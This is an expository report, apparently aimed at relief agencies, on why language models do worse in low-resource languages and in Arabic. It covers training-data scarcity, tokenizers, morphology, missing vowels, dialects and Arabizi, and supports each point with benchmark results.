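Scarcity affects rare words first. Suppose a word makes up the same share of web text in English, Arabic and Yoruba. For each time it appears in the Yoruba text, it appears about 730 times in the Arabic and 48,000 times in the English. Each appearance in training changes a model's parameters only slightly, and a word that appears a few times may appear in only one kind of context. If a word for "water" appears only in articles about irrigation, the model has little chance to learn how people use it when their homes flood. The Lebanese word in the woman's post from University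 Street is probably rarer than the total amount of Arabic text suggests, because so much written Arabic is formal.

Developers can compensate by showing the model scarce text more often. One common method, temperature sampling, raises each language's share of the training data to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to total 100%. With τ = 3.3, Arabic's 733-fold lead over Yoruba shrinks to about 7-fold. Each Yoruba page then appears in training about 100 times as often as each Arabic page.

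Repeated text is worth less each time. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments and modeled this loss of value. If U is the amount of unique text and D is the total amount read, repeats included, then once D exceeds U:

effective text = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

The constant λ sets how fast repetition loses its value. If λ were 0.5, for example, four readings would be worth about 2.6 times as much as one, and no amount of repetition would be worth more than 3 times as much. The experiments showed these diminishing returns in Hindi and Swahili, so repeating a small collection helps only up to a point and can't replace a large one.

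All the languages in a model share its parameters, so they may also interfere with one another, a problem researchers call the "curse of multilinguality". Longpre and colleagues found that a model's predictions in a given language got worse as they added other languages, but less so in larger models. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) isolates the effect in models that read text as images by adding languages while keeping the amount of text and computation for each original language constant. Scores fell on all five benchmarks, but a larger model more than made up for the loss.

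Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found hardly any competition between languages. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages, always with 40% English. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, the English penalty (the training loss described earlier) was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. The added languages were the rarest and took up little of the training, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that rare languages do little harm to common ones, but not that the model learns the rare ones well. When the team used temperature sampling to give small languages more weight, the average penalty in other languages rose by up to 0.1, which corresponds to giving the right token about 10% less probability. They attribute this to the limited size of the models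 and the poor quality of much of the text in small languages.

In principle, many languages can fit in one model. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model uses to represent text has to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages, so going from 100 languages to 200 takes the same extra space as going from 10 to 20. In the paper's experiments, quality still fell as languages were added, by an amount that depended on data and computation. Competition between languages is therefore mainly a problem for the small models that agencies are likely to run.

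**Instruction training.** After a model has learned from raw text, developers train it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. They do this mostly in high-resource languages, which may be why Qwen3-8B lost only 2 points in French on reading but 26 on following instructions. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) measured how this stage affects a model's grammar. It used pairs of sentences in 101 languages that differed in a single word ending or other inflection, and checked whether the model gave the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The table averages the results for the largest model from each of six open-weight families.

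| Web text in the language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of the margin over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion tokens | 97.9% | 94.5% | 7% |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 93.9% | 89.9% | 9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 83.2% | 79.0% | 13% |
| Up to 10 million | 65.3% | 62.5% | 18% |

The languages with the least text lost the fewest percentage points, but only because their scores were already low. Part of the decline may come from the test, since Chen and Jumelet put the sentences in a chat format for the trained models but not for the originals. The decline also varies by developer. The largest Gemma 4 model lost more than 9 points on average across languages, while the largest Qwen 3.5 model lost 1.

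A language can have plenty of text and still lack labeled examples. Suppose an agency pays people to label 2,000 Arabic posts. If requests are as rare as in HumAID, the standard English collection, about 68 of the posts will be requests. If the agency keeps a fifth of the posts for testing, the classifier will learn from about 54 requests and be tested on about 14. Fifty-four is very few for learning to distinguish a plea for help from an offer of help, and 14 is too few for a reliable test, because each missed request lowers measured recall by about 7 percentage points. An agency that prompts an LLM instead of training a classifier still needs labeled examples for testing.

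### Nine models and 30 languages

Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Equality has a Price* that open-weight models do badly in languages with little text but two commercial models do not, which suggests that scarce text doesn't cause the whole gap. They had nine models play 14 dialogue games in the 24 official languages of the European Union and in Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian. In one game, the model describes a word without using certain other words, and a second copy of the model guesses it. Other games involve negotiating over items, finding a way through a map or working out whether two pictures match.

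A program checks each move against the rules, so the games need no answer key. Each model played 400 games per language (380 in Chinese, which has no five-letter words for Wordle), or about 108,000 in all. A model's score is the share of games it finished without breaking the rules, multiplied by its average result in those games. GPT-5.4 finished 98.1% of its English games with an average of 93.6, for a score of 91.8.

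| Model | English | Arabic | Irish | Maltese | Average of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (commercial) | 91.8 | 79.1 | 84.9 | 92.0 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (commercial) | 84.4 | 69.1 | 76.3 | 75.6 | 78.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 60.2 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 62.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.8 | 52.1 | 37.8 | 64.3 | 58.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 68.2 | 47.1 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 50.6 | 49.9 | 16.9 | 34.2 | 50.3 |
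| Qwen3.6-35B | 55.6 | 34.7 | 32.4 | 40.1 | 46.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 54.6 | 39.3 | 19.3 | 12.3 | 40.5 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 21.4 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 16.0 |

Both commercial models beat every open-weight model in all 30 languages. In Irish, the weaker commercial model scored 35.8 points higher than the best open-weight model. Two large public web collections hold about 35 trillion words of English but under 2 billion each of Irish and Maltese. Across the 30 languages, the correlation between the amount of text and the open-weight models' scores was 0.72. For the two commercial models, the correlations were close to zero (0.03 and 0.06).

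Model size doesn't explain the ranking of the open-weight models. Mistral-Large-3 has 675 billion parameters and averaged about 10 points less than Gemma 4, which has 26 billion. Money may matter more, since the open-weight models tended to do better in languages whose speakers have larger economies. The commercial models showed no such pattern. The median language cost 31% more to run than English and scored 10% lower.

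The Arabic results need careful interpretation. Of the 30 languages, Arabic was the worst for Claude Opus 4.8 and the third worst for GPT-5.4, well below Maltese, which has far less text. Much of the loss came from games that ended early. Claude Opus 4.8 finished 94.1% of its games in English but 83.5% in Arabic, while its average score in finished games fell less, from 89.6 to 82.8. Other models had translated the game instructions, and native speakers checked the translations in only six languages, not including Arabic. Hakimov and colleagues acknowledge that the program sometimes failed to read valid replies.

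Spanish was Claude Opus 4.8's worst official EU language, and a shortage of Spanish text can't be the reason. Flaws in the games probably account for some of these differences, and each model played only one round per language. Such noise would also hide a weak link between the amount of text and the commercial models' scores, so a correlation near zero doesn't prove that the amount of text has no effect. The high scores in Maltese are better evidence, because a badly translated game is unlikely to inflate a model's score.

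### What could make up for missing text

Hakimov and colleagues conclude that models can serve small languages as well as English, but not if they are trained only on public web crawls. The first claim holds up for Maltese, but the claim about web crawls is less certain because the companies that built the models don't disclose their training data, and the models differ in other ways too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, scored almost the same in Maltese as in English but far worse in Irish, although Maltese and Irish both have very little web text.

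One possibility is private data, such as books, newspapers or broadcast archives that a company can license but that no public crawl contains. Irish and Maltese are good candidates because both are official EU languages with public institutions and professional translators. Many languages in classes 0 and 1 may have no such archive to license.

Companies can also make synthetic data, for example by having a strong model translate English text into Maltese. The quality of the data depends on how well that model already handles the language. Even Gemini 3 Flash failed on most texts that went through Quechua and Guarani in the round-trip test. A model trained on such translations would learn the same mistakes, unless speakers of the language corrected them first.

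A third explanation is transfer, in which a model applies what it has learned from one language to another. Serbian scored slightly higher than Spanish in the dialogue games, although it has only a seventieth as much web text, and the closely related Croatian may have helped. Longpre and colleagues measured transfer by training models on pairs of languages and scoring each pair on a scale where zero means no effect. Pairs that shared a writing system averaged −0.23, and other pairs −0.39. Sharing a model therefore slowed learning on average, though less when the languages used the same script. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner.

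A related language seems to help most when data is very scarce. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on Slavic languages with either English or Russian as the main language. The two worked equally well until the main language made up more than half of the text, after which Russian was slightly better. Using both worked best. If much of commercial models' ability in low-resource languages comes from transfer between languages, a language with its own script and no data-rich relative will benefit least.

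These results do not show that scarcity has stopped mattering. Irish and Maltese are in Joshi's class 2, and the dialogue-game study includes no languages from classes 0 or 1. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested how well five models could write long texts in 141 languages, checking whether each text was in the requested language. All five models were almost perfect in class 5, and their scores were close together in classes 2 to 4 but far apart in classes 0 and 1.

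The models also rarely refused to answer when a language was too hard for them. Mukherjee and colleagues gave them that option, but on most tasks they answered more than 94% of the time, often wrongly. Asking a model which languages it supports doesn't help much either, since Llama 4 Maverick listed anywhere from 1 to 183 depending on how the researchers worded the question. A relief agency would have to test a model on labeled posts to find out whether it can sort posts in one of these languages, but there are almost no labeled posts for languages in classes 0 and 1.

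## Whether complex word structure makes a language harder for a model

The second premise is that complex word structure, as well as scarce data, causes models to make errors. A language that packs a whole clause into one word has far more distinct words than English, so each word is rarer and a model has fewer chances to learn it. But many languages with complex words also have little training text, and many use scripts that take up more storage, so it is hard to tell which of these causes a given error. Most of the evidence points to data and to the way software encodes text. Arabic does have its own problem, because writers leave out most short vowels, and sometimes only a short vowel distinguishes a call for help from a report of a rescue.

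### How Arabic builds words

Most Arabic words combine a root, usually three consonants that carry a general meaning, with a pattern of vowels and other letters. *Morphemes Without Borders* (Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the root k-t-b, "write", which becomes *maktūb*, "written". The pattern's letters go in front of the root and between its consonants, so no single cut can separate the root from the pattern. English has a few words like this, such as "sing", "sang" and "sung".

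Short words and pronouns then attach to the front and back. The single word وسينقذونهم means "and they will rescue them":

| Letters | What they add |
|---|---|
| و | "and" |
| س | "will" |
| ي | the subject is "he" or "they" |
| نقذ | the root n-q-dh, "rescue" |
| ون | the subject is plural, so "they" |
| هم | "them" |

*YallaMorph* (Reda, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, under this system, 9,333 verbs could in theory produce 2.2 million forms without attached words and 754 million with them, or about 81,000 per verb. Most of these never occur in practice, but a keyword list for rescue requests still has to allow for many forms of "rescue".

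### What missing vowels can hide

Arabic has letters for long vowels but shows short vowels and doubled consonants with small marks above and below the letters. Writers normally omit these marks except in children's books and religious texts, as *Proper Noun Diacritization for Arabic Wikipedia* (2025) notes. Readers fill in the missing sounds from context, which is harder for software. In *Lemmatization as a Classification Task* (2025), a program that lists every possible analysis of a word produced an average of 15 analyses per word.

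The word علقت shows why this matters in an emergency. With the marks added, it has at least four readings:

| With marks | Pronunciation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| عَلِقْتُ | *ʿaliqtu* | I got stuck |
| عَلِقَتْ | *ʿaliqat* | she got stuck |
| عَلَّقْتُ | *ʿallaqtu* | I commented |
| عَلَّقَتْ | *ʿallaqat* | she commented |

All four look the same in an ordinary post. The next word may not help, because Arabic speakers use the same preposition, على, for getting stuck "on" a roof and commenting "on" a photo, and only the noun after it shows which is meant.

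An even closer pair shares the spelling أنقذونا, which can be read as *anqidhūnā* ("rescue us!") or *anqadhūnā* ("they rescued us"), depending on which short vowel the reader supplies. In HumAID's scheme, the plea is an urgent need and the report is probably a rescue effort. GPT-4o often confused these two classes even in English, where the wording differs.

People seldom mix up such words, because the rest of the message makes the meaning clear. An LLM also reads the whole post, unlike a keyword rule, but a post with only أنقذونا and a street name provides very little context. There is little evidence on how well models handle such words. In *Grounding Arabic LLMs in the Doha Historical Dictionary* (2026), most of the problems with two models built for Arabic, Fanar and ALLaM, came from confusing the word in question with a similar phrase or with a word that had different vowel marks. However,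 the questions were about entries in a historical dictionary, which are very different from everyday posts.

### How a tokenizer cuts up a word

Before a model reads anything, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Most developers build the tokenizer's vocabulary with a method called byte-pair encoding, which Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, discuss in their survey of why models do better in some languages. It works like this:

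1. A program converts a large sample of text into bytes, the units in which computers store it. An English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three.
2. The vocabulary starts with the 256 possible bytes, each as its own token.
3. The program finds the two neighboring tokens that occur together most often and adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new token.
4. It repeats the search until the vocabulary reaches a set size, sometimes about 250,000 tokens.

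The ten letters of وسينقذونهم start as 20 one-byte tokens. Early merges join the two bytes of each letter, and later ones join common neighbors, such as ون and هم. But the complete word is probably too rare to get its own token, so it stays in several pieces. Because the merges depend only on frequency, the pieces need not match the parts that carry meaning. A tokenizer could cut the root نقذ in two, for instance, and attach its last letter to the plural ending.

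The number of tokens per word depends heavily on how much Arabic the sample contained. Alakeel and colleagues counted them in Arabic newspaper text and in transcripts of Egyptian phone calls. The English counts come from *The African Language Tax* (2026), which used different texts.

| Tokenizer | Arabic news | Egyptian phone calls | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 3.33 | 1.23 |
| Llama 3 | 2.15 | 1.94 | 1.23 |
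| Qwen3 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 1.69 | 1.22 |

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's tokenizer for GPT-4o, the number of tokens per Arabic word fell by more than half, so Arabic's word structure alone does not determine the count. The GPT-5 models use the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, according to *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026). ALLaM's tokenizer, designed for Arabic, uses only 1.24 tokens per Arabic word, about the same as the other tokenizers use per English word.

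Comparing the number of tokens needed for the same content is better than comparing tokens per word, since one Arabic word may express what takes five words in English. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026) did this with ten sentences, which GPT-4.1's tokenizer split into an average of 11.5 tokens in standard Arabic and 7.1 in English, a ratio of 1.62. For Mistral-7B, an older open-weight model, the ratio was 3.94. The sample is very small, and at least one sentence put Arabic at a disadvantage. It asked for a definition of "tokenization", which the Arabic version translated as "the process of dividing into symbols".

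Extra tokens increase expense and processing time. At a ratio of 1.62, an agency that pays by the token would pay about 60% more for a model to process the same posts in Arabic. The choice of provider can matter more than the language. *M-GATE* found that the same Khmer text could cost about six times as much with one company's tokenizer as with another's. Extra tokens also reduce how much a model learns from a fixed number of training tokens. A billion tokens hold about 250 million words of Arabic news with GPT-4's tokenizer and 570 million with GPT-4o's.

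### The older view, and the case against it

Two 2018 studies, both described by Shani and colleagues, gave researchers good reason to think that grammar itself made some languages harder for models. In a study of 21 languages, Cotterell and colleagues found that models did worse in those with richer morphology, and that the effect largely disappeared when they replaced every word with its dictionary form. Gerz and colleagues reported similar differences across 50 languages. The usual explanation was that rich morphology spreads the training examples over too many rare word forms.

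Arnett and Bergen (2024) challenged this explanation in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* They compared agglutinative and fusional languages. In agglutinative languages, words are strings of parts that mostly have one meaning each. The Turkish *arabaları*, for example, consists of *araba* (car), *lar* (plural) and *ı* (object of the verb). In fusional languages, one ending has several meanings at once, like the "s" in "writes", which marks the present tense, the third person and the singular.

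Arnett and Bergen began by confirming that the gap was real. When they reanalyzed the results of Gerz and colleagues and allowed for the amount of training text, agglutinative languages still did worse. The same was true of larger multilingual models on standard tests, and of 1,989 small models that each learned a single language. The measure for the small models was perplexity, which comes from the training penalty described earlier:

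perplexity = e^(total penalty / number of tokens)

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better.

They then tested three possible causes. One was that tokenizers cut agglutinative words in the wrong places. To check this, they created MorphScore, which measures how often a tokenizer cuts at a known boundary between two parts of a word, and applied it to 22 languages. Agglutinative languages averaged 66.3% and fusional ones 53.3%, the reverse of what they had expected. A higher MorphScore was also not associated with lower perplexity.

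Another possible explanation was that tokenizers encode agglutinative languages less efficiently. When Arnett and Bergen compared translations of the same text, the agglutinative versions averaged 3.5% more tokens, but length did not predict perplexity. They also measured how evenly each text used the tokenizer's vocabulary, which accounted for about 3% of the variation in perplexity, compared with 10% for language type, so most of the gap remained unexplained.

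The last hypothesis was that the models had learned from unequal amounts of text, even when the amounts looked equal. A language's byte premium is the number of bytes it needs to store a text, divided by the number English needs for the same content:

byte premium = bytes in the language / bytes in English

A language with a byte premium of 3 needs 30 megabytes to hold what takes 10 megabytes in English, so if developers give both languages 10 megabytes, that language gets a third of the content. Arnett and Bergen therefore used the Goldfish models, single-language models whose developers scaled the training text by byte premium. Across 154 languages, average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). They concluded that no language is harder for a model to learn because of its morphological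 type.

A script that needs two bytes per letter can have a byte premium well below 2. The woman's post from University Street is 111 bytes in Arabic and 102 in English translation, a ratio of 1.09. Much of the saving comes from leaving out vowels, which also makes written Arabic ambiguous.

### Why that conclusion goes too far

A difference that misses the threshold for significance may still be real. In the Goldfish comparison, the 11-point gap (p = 0.077) has a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point in favor of agglutinative languages to about 23 points against them, so the data are compatible with no gap or a fairly large one. The argument also requires agglutinative languages to have higher byte premiums, and that difference just missed the threshold too (p = 0.052). Arnett and Bergen took the byte premium result as support for a difference, even though they took the 11-point gap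 as a sign that there was none.

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux raise a more basic objection in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025). The Goldfish models differed from the earlier ones in their tokenizers, vocabulary sizes and training collections, as well as in how their developers measured the training text. The comparison also covered a different set of languages, and only three languages appeared in all three of Arnett and Bergen's tests. Any of these differences could have narrowed the gap.

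Poelman and colleagues also doubt the measurements. MorphScore checks one boundary per word and ignores unnecessary cuts, so a tokenizer that splits "gathered" into eight letters gets a perfect score. Arnett and Bergen checked whether extra cuts explained the higher scores of agglutinative languages and found they did not, but the measure remains crude. Perplexity is also hard to compare between languages. A Spanish sentence about chess could be translated as "Do you know how to play chess" or "Can you play chess". One of these might be easier for a model to predict, so the translator's choice could determine which language looks harder.

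A clean experiment would train pairs of models with the same language, tokenizer, design and test text, and scale the amount of training data for only one model in each pair. Poelman and colleagues describe this design but did not carry it out. They suggest that agglutinative languages are harder because more tokens can follow any given token inside a word. In European Parliament records, an average of 2.1 tokens could follow in English and 7.1 in Finnish. The mechanism is plausible, but they measured it in texts and did not show that it raises a model's error rate. Shani and colleagues, writing after this exchange, still mostly side with Arnett and Bergen. They think the same grammatical feature can look harmful with one tokenizer or training budget and nearly harmless with another.

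Both sides have only indirect evidence about Arabic. None of the 22 languages in MorphScore belongs to the Semitic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. Arnett and Bergen also limited the test to words made by joining a stem and another part. This excludes words whose stem changes internally, as happens when Arabic fits a root into a pattern. Model size also limits the evidence, because the largest of the 1,989 small models had 29.5 million parameters, about 270 times fewer than Llama 3.1 8B, which itself counts as small in 2026.

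### Tests on Arabic itself

Alakeel and colleagues tested directly whether models can apply Arabic patterns. They gave each model a root and a pattern and asked for the resulting word. Some roots were real, but the researchers invented 20 others so that a model could not answer from memory. The table compares each model's accuracy with the share of meaningful word parts that its tokenizer kept whole in newspaper text.

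| Model | Word parts kept whole | Correct, real roots | Correct, invented roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 95% | 92% |
| ALLaM | 84% | 67% | 20% |
| Fanar | 49% | 57% | 52% |
| Qwen3 | 53% | 43% | 30% |
| Llama 3 | 43% | 26% | 10% |

GPT-4 came second despite having the worst tokenizer for Arabic. ALLaM kept most word parts whole, largely because its tokenizer seldom splits words, but it failed on four out of five invented roots. Splitting words well is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for forming Arabic words correctly. The comparison shows that a strong model can learn root-and-pattern grammar from badly split text, but it does not prove that tokenizers are irrelevant, because the seven models in the study also differ in size, training data and ability to follow instructions.

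YallaMorph is a much harder test, with 663,804 items. In each, the model gets a dictionary word and a list of features, such as tense, number and attached pronouns, and must produce the exact form. Given ten examples, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, got 67.0% right without vowel marks and 51.9% with them. Without marks, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 60.7%, Fanar 36.5% and Qwen2.5-7B 13.0%.

These scores sound alarming, but the benchmark is full of words that hardly anybody writes. About 60% of the requested forms never occur in the large Arabic collection that Reda and colleagues used to estimate frequency. Another 13% do not exist, and GPT-5.4 usually invented a form for these when it should have answered that there was none. Its accuracy without vowel marks depended on how common the form was:

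| Occurrences in the collection | GPT-5.4 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 million to 10 million | 90.2% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 86.3% |
| 1 to 10 | 81.6% |
| None | 71.1% |

This pattern supports part of the older view, because rare forms cause more errors and Arabic grammar produces many of them. But the drop in accuracy is gradual. GPT-5.4 correctly formed most of the words missing from the collection, so it must have learned rules as well as individual words. Attached words also caused little difficulty. Without vowel marks, accuracy was 66.6% on words with attachments and 67.9% on words without them. Reda and colleagues examined 100 of the model's errors on words with attachments, and only four involved the form or order of the attached parts.

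Triage software only has to read such words, which is usually easier than producing them. A model could recognize وسينقذونهم from its root and a few familiar letters without being able to spell it. Tests in which models judge Arabic sentences are closer to this task, though they often concern fine points of grammar. In M-GATE, models judge whether a sentence is correct and are scored from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. The best models reached only 0.41 in Arabic, on sentences that linguists had chosen because other models had misjudged them. Models that do poorly on those hard sentences scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on ordinary errors across several languages. Since the sentences differ between languages, the Arabic score can't show that Arabic is harder than, say, German.

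*AraLingBench* (2025) tested more than 30 models on Arabic grammar, morphology, spelling, reading comprehension and syntax. Many models that did well on general exams had trouble with grammar and morphology. These results are a weak guide to how well a model would triage messages, because many native speakers would struggle to name the grammatical case of a noun in a message they understand.

### Grammar, encoding and data

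In M-GATE's translation test, a language's share of web text (on a logarithmic scale) correlated with its score at 0.86 across 29 languages, so data share alone could account for about three quarters of the variation. Comparing languages with similar amounts of data helps to separate the effect of word structure from that of data. Quechua and Fijian both have very little text online, and they scored almost the same (0.30 and 0.29), although Quechua is strongly agglutinative and Fijian has much simpler words. In the reading test described earlier, Qwen3-8B lost far more in Hindi than in Arabic, although Hindi words are simpler in structure.

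*Jais 3* (2026) nearly holds the encoding constant. Its developers, led by a university in Abu Dhabi, started from K2 Horizon, a family of general models whose tokenizer was trained on a sample that was about a quarter Arabic. They trained the models further on Arabic and English without changing the tokenizer or the models' design. Average Arabic scores rose by 9 to 35 points, depending on the model, so an efficient tokenizer had evidently not been enough. The extra training included instructions and practice tasks as well as ordinary text, so the gains can't be attributed to raw text alone. The developers also didn't have enough naturally written Arabic. It made up only about 19% of the main training mixture, and they filled much of the rest with translated and synthetic Arabic.

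Data therefore accounts for most of the gap that researchers once blamed on grammar. Encoding mainly raises the cost, though it can also make data scarcer when developers allocate training text by bytes or tokens. Both are engineering choices, and the fall from 4.01 to 1.76 tokens per word shows how quickly a company can improve one of them. Grammar matters mainly because it creates many rare word forms, which hurt small models much more than large ones. This is a serious concern for an agency that runs a 7-billion-parameter model on its own machines, even if the problem has nearly disappeared in the strongest models.

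Missing vowels are a different problem, because the text does not contain the information. More Arabic training data can help a model predict from context whether أنقذونا is a plea ("rescue us") or good news ("they rescued us"), but no tokenizer can restore the vowel. An agency could test for this with little effort by writing pairs of short posts, one for each meaning, and checking whether the model puts them in different categories.

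## Dialects, Latin-letter spelling and mixed languages

Benchmarks for "Arabic" nearly always test Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Yet most everyday conversation among the more than 400 million speakers of Arabic is in regional dialects, according to Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*. A person asking for help will probably write the way they talk, and may also type in Latin letters or switch to French mid-sentence. A model can do well on MSA exams despite having had little training on such text.

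### One plea in four versions

The woman on University Street wrote in Lebanese Arabic. The table shows her post alongside a formal version, a Moroccan version, and her own words in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters and digits.

| English | MSA | Lebanese | Moroccan | Lebanese in Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The water has reached | وصل الماء | المي وصلت | الما وصل | el may weslet |
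| the first floor | إلى الطابق الأول | للطابق الأول | للطابق اللول | lal tabe2 el awwal |
| on University Street | في شارع الجامعة | بشارع الجامعة | فشارع الجامعة | b share3 el jem3a |
| we have children with us | معنا أطفال | معنا ولاد | معانا دراري | ma3na wled |
| help us | نرجو المساعدة | حدا يساعدنا | شي حد يعاوننا | 7ada yse3edna |

Only three words in the Lebanese post, "first", "University" and "with us", are spelled the same in the formal version, and none of them indicates an emergency. The words for water, children and help all differ, and the Moroccan version uses another verb for helping. The keyword مساعدة ("help") would match only the formal version.

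Some dialect words also resemble unrelated standard ones. In *Mizan*, a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) give the example of *hwaya*, which means "many" in Iraq but looks like *hiwaya*, the standard word for "hobby". A model that has learned only the standard word could misinterpret a report of many injured people.

Without a standard spelling, speakers of the same dialect may write the same word differently, and a model has to learn each extra spelling as another rare word. Al Kautsar and colleagues collected the same dialogues in MSA and in 13 national dialects. The dialect half was slightly shorter, yet it contained 30,894 different words, compared with 22,116 in the MSA half. Thirteen dialects naturally have a larger vocabulary than one standard language, but the lack of spelling rules probably adds to the count.

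### Arabic in Latin letters

Arabizi began on early phones that did not properly support Arabic script. Writers choose the Latin letters that sound closest and use digits for sounds that English and French lack. *Can Character-based Language Models Improve Downstream Task Performance* (2021) explains that the digit 3 stands for the consonant ع because the two look alike. Cleaning software that deletes digits would turn *share3* ("street") into the English word "share".

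*Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah et al., 2026) surveyed 189 Arabic speakers, who spelled common words from their own dialects. Lebanese participants produced an average of 3.8 spellings per word and Algerians 6.6. For one Egyptian verb form, 25 people produced eight spellings, including *bet2ol*, *bet2ool* and *bt2ol*. An older study cited in the paper found 69 spellings of "God willing" in Algerian comments, so no keyword list could cover Arabizi.

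Participants from the same country often used the same spelling, but spellings differed between countries. Most Moroccan participants wrote رقيق ("thin") as *r9i9*, while most Lebanese participants wrote it as *r2i2*. The digit 8 stands for the sound *gh* in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia but for *h* in Algeria and Morocco. A model trained on Egyptian Arabizi may therefore misread Moroccan posts.

Arabizi also merges words that Arabic script keeps apart, because writers use the same Latin letter for long and short vowels. Keleg and colleagues mention *matar*, which can mean "rain" or "airport". During a flood, a location tool could read "rain" as "airport" and place a message in the wrong part of the city. The name of the woman's street is ambiguous in the same way, since *jem3a* can mean "university" or "Friday".

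Arabizi can show the short vowels that Arabic script leaves out, so it can distinguish *anqizuna* ("rescue us") from *anqazuna* ("they rescued us"). But people often drop these vowels when they type.

Arabizi may be in decline. Among participants from the five main countries, more said their use had fallen since they started texting than said it had risen, and ten Egyptians had given it up. But the team recruited largely through social media and research mailing lists, so the results do not represent whole populations. Another study found that Arabizi was widespread among Egyptians aged 17 to 23. Some participants said they needed it to write to Arabs abroad who cannot read Arabic script, and those people might well pass on a call for help.

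Others liked not having to change keyboards when they mixed languages. *Jais 2* (2026) notes that Moroccan Arabic has absorbed words from French, Spanish and Amazigh, the language family of North Africa's Berber peoples. Many speakers also insert whole French phrases. The woman on University Street might have written "L'eau weslet lal premier étage, ma3na wled, au secours!" A language-identification tool that assigns one language to each post could tag this as French, which would keep it out of an Arabic collection.

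### How much accuracy dialects cost

Most dialect tests use Arabic script, so they measure the effect of vocabulary and grammar but not of Arabizi. *DIALECTALARABICMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 open-weight models of 1 billion to 13 billion parameters on 3,135 exam questions in English, MSA and the dialects of Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia, Syria and the United Arab Emirates. The models averaged 62.8% in English, 51.9% in MSA and 47.7% in the dialects, with Moroccan lowest at 45.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so switching from MSA to a dialect reduced the models' margin over guessing by about a sixth.

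Al Kautsar and colleagues tested models on everyday conversation, using 3,471 short dialogues that native speakers prepared in MSA and in their own dialects. The models had to pick the culturally appropriate reply from three options. GPT-5 did about equally well in both, while several models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 3 to 7 points lower in dialect than in MSA.

Dialects also differ within a country. Egyptian language resources are mostly in the prestigious dialect of educated people in Cairo. In *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026) compared it with Sa'idi, a less prestigious dialect from the south. They took existing exam questions and swapped grammatical features, such as verb prefixes, between the two dialects. With one feature changed, the three models they tested lost less than 2 points on each benchmark, except for one slight gain.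 With two or more features changed, the losses ranged from 0.8 to 3.9 points.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily report a much larger gap for Iraqi Arabic, 14 to 18 points for most of the 27 systems they tested. The table compares examples from all four studies. The starting score is for MSA, except in the Sa'idi test, where it is for the Cairo dialect.

| Test | Model | Starting score | Dialect score | Change in points |
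|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, five dialects | Average of 19 models | 51.9% | 47.7% | −4.2 |
| Dialogues, 13 dialects | GPT-5 | 94.3% | 94.8% | +0.5 |
| Dialogues, 13 dialects | SILMA 9B | 78.3% | 71.6% | −6.7 |
| Dialogues, 13 dialects | Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 35.4% | 0.0 |
| Exam questions, Sa'idi grammar | Jais 2 8B | 57.2% | 53.3% | −3.9 |
| Iraqi benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 84.4% | −15.6 |

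The Iraqi gap is little evidence about dialect, because the Iraqi score averages three tasks, and one of them, extracting details such as the reference number from official letters, has no counterpart on the MSA side. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% on the letters, so to reach its Iraqi average it must have answered nearly every question about Iraqi words and Iraqi general knowledge correctly, which means the letters account for almost the whole gap.

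Some of the small drops are just as misleading. Qwen3-8B's score did not fall in dialect because it was already about as low as guessing among three replies, which would score 33.3%. In the exam questions, much of the vocabulary stayed the same. Altakrori and colleagues told translators to keep standard terms where a speaker would naturally use them, and technical subjects have many such terms. The researchers measured the overlap between two versions by dividing the number of different words they shared by the number that appeared in either. The overlap with MSA was 0.70 for Saudi and 0.41 for Moroccan, which also had the lowest scores.

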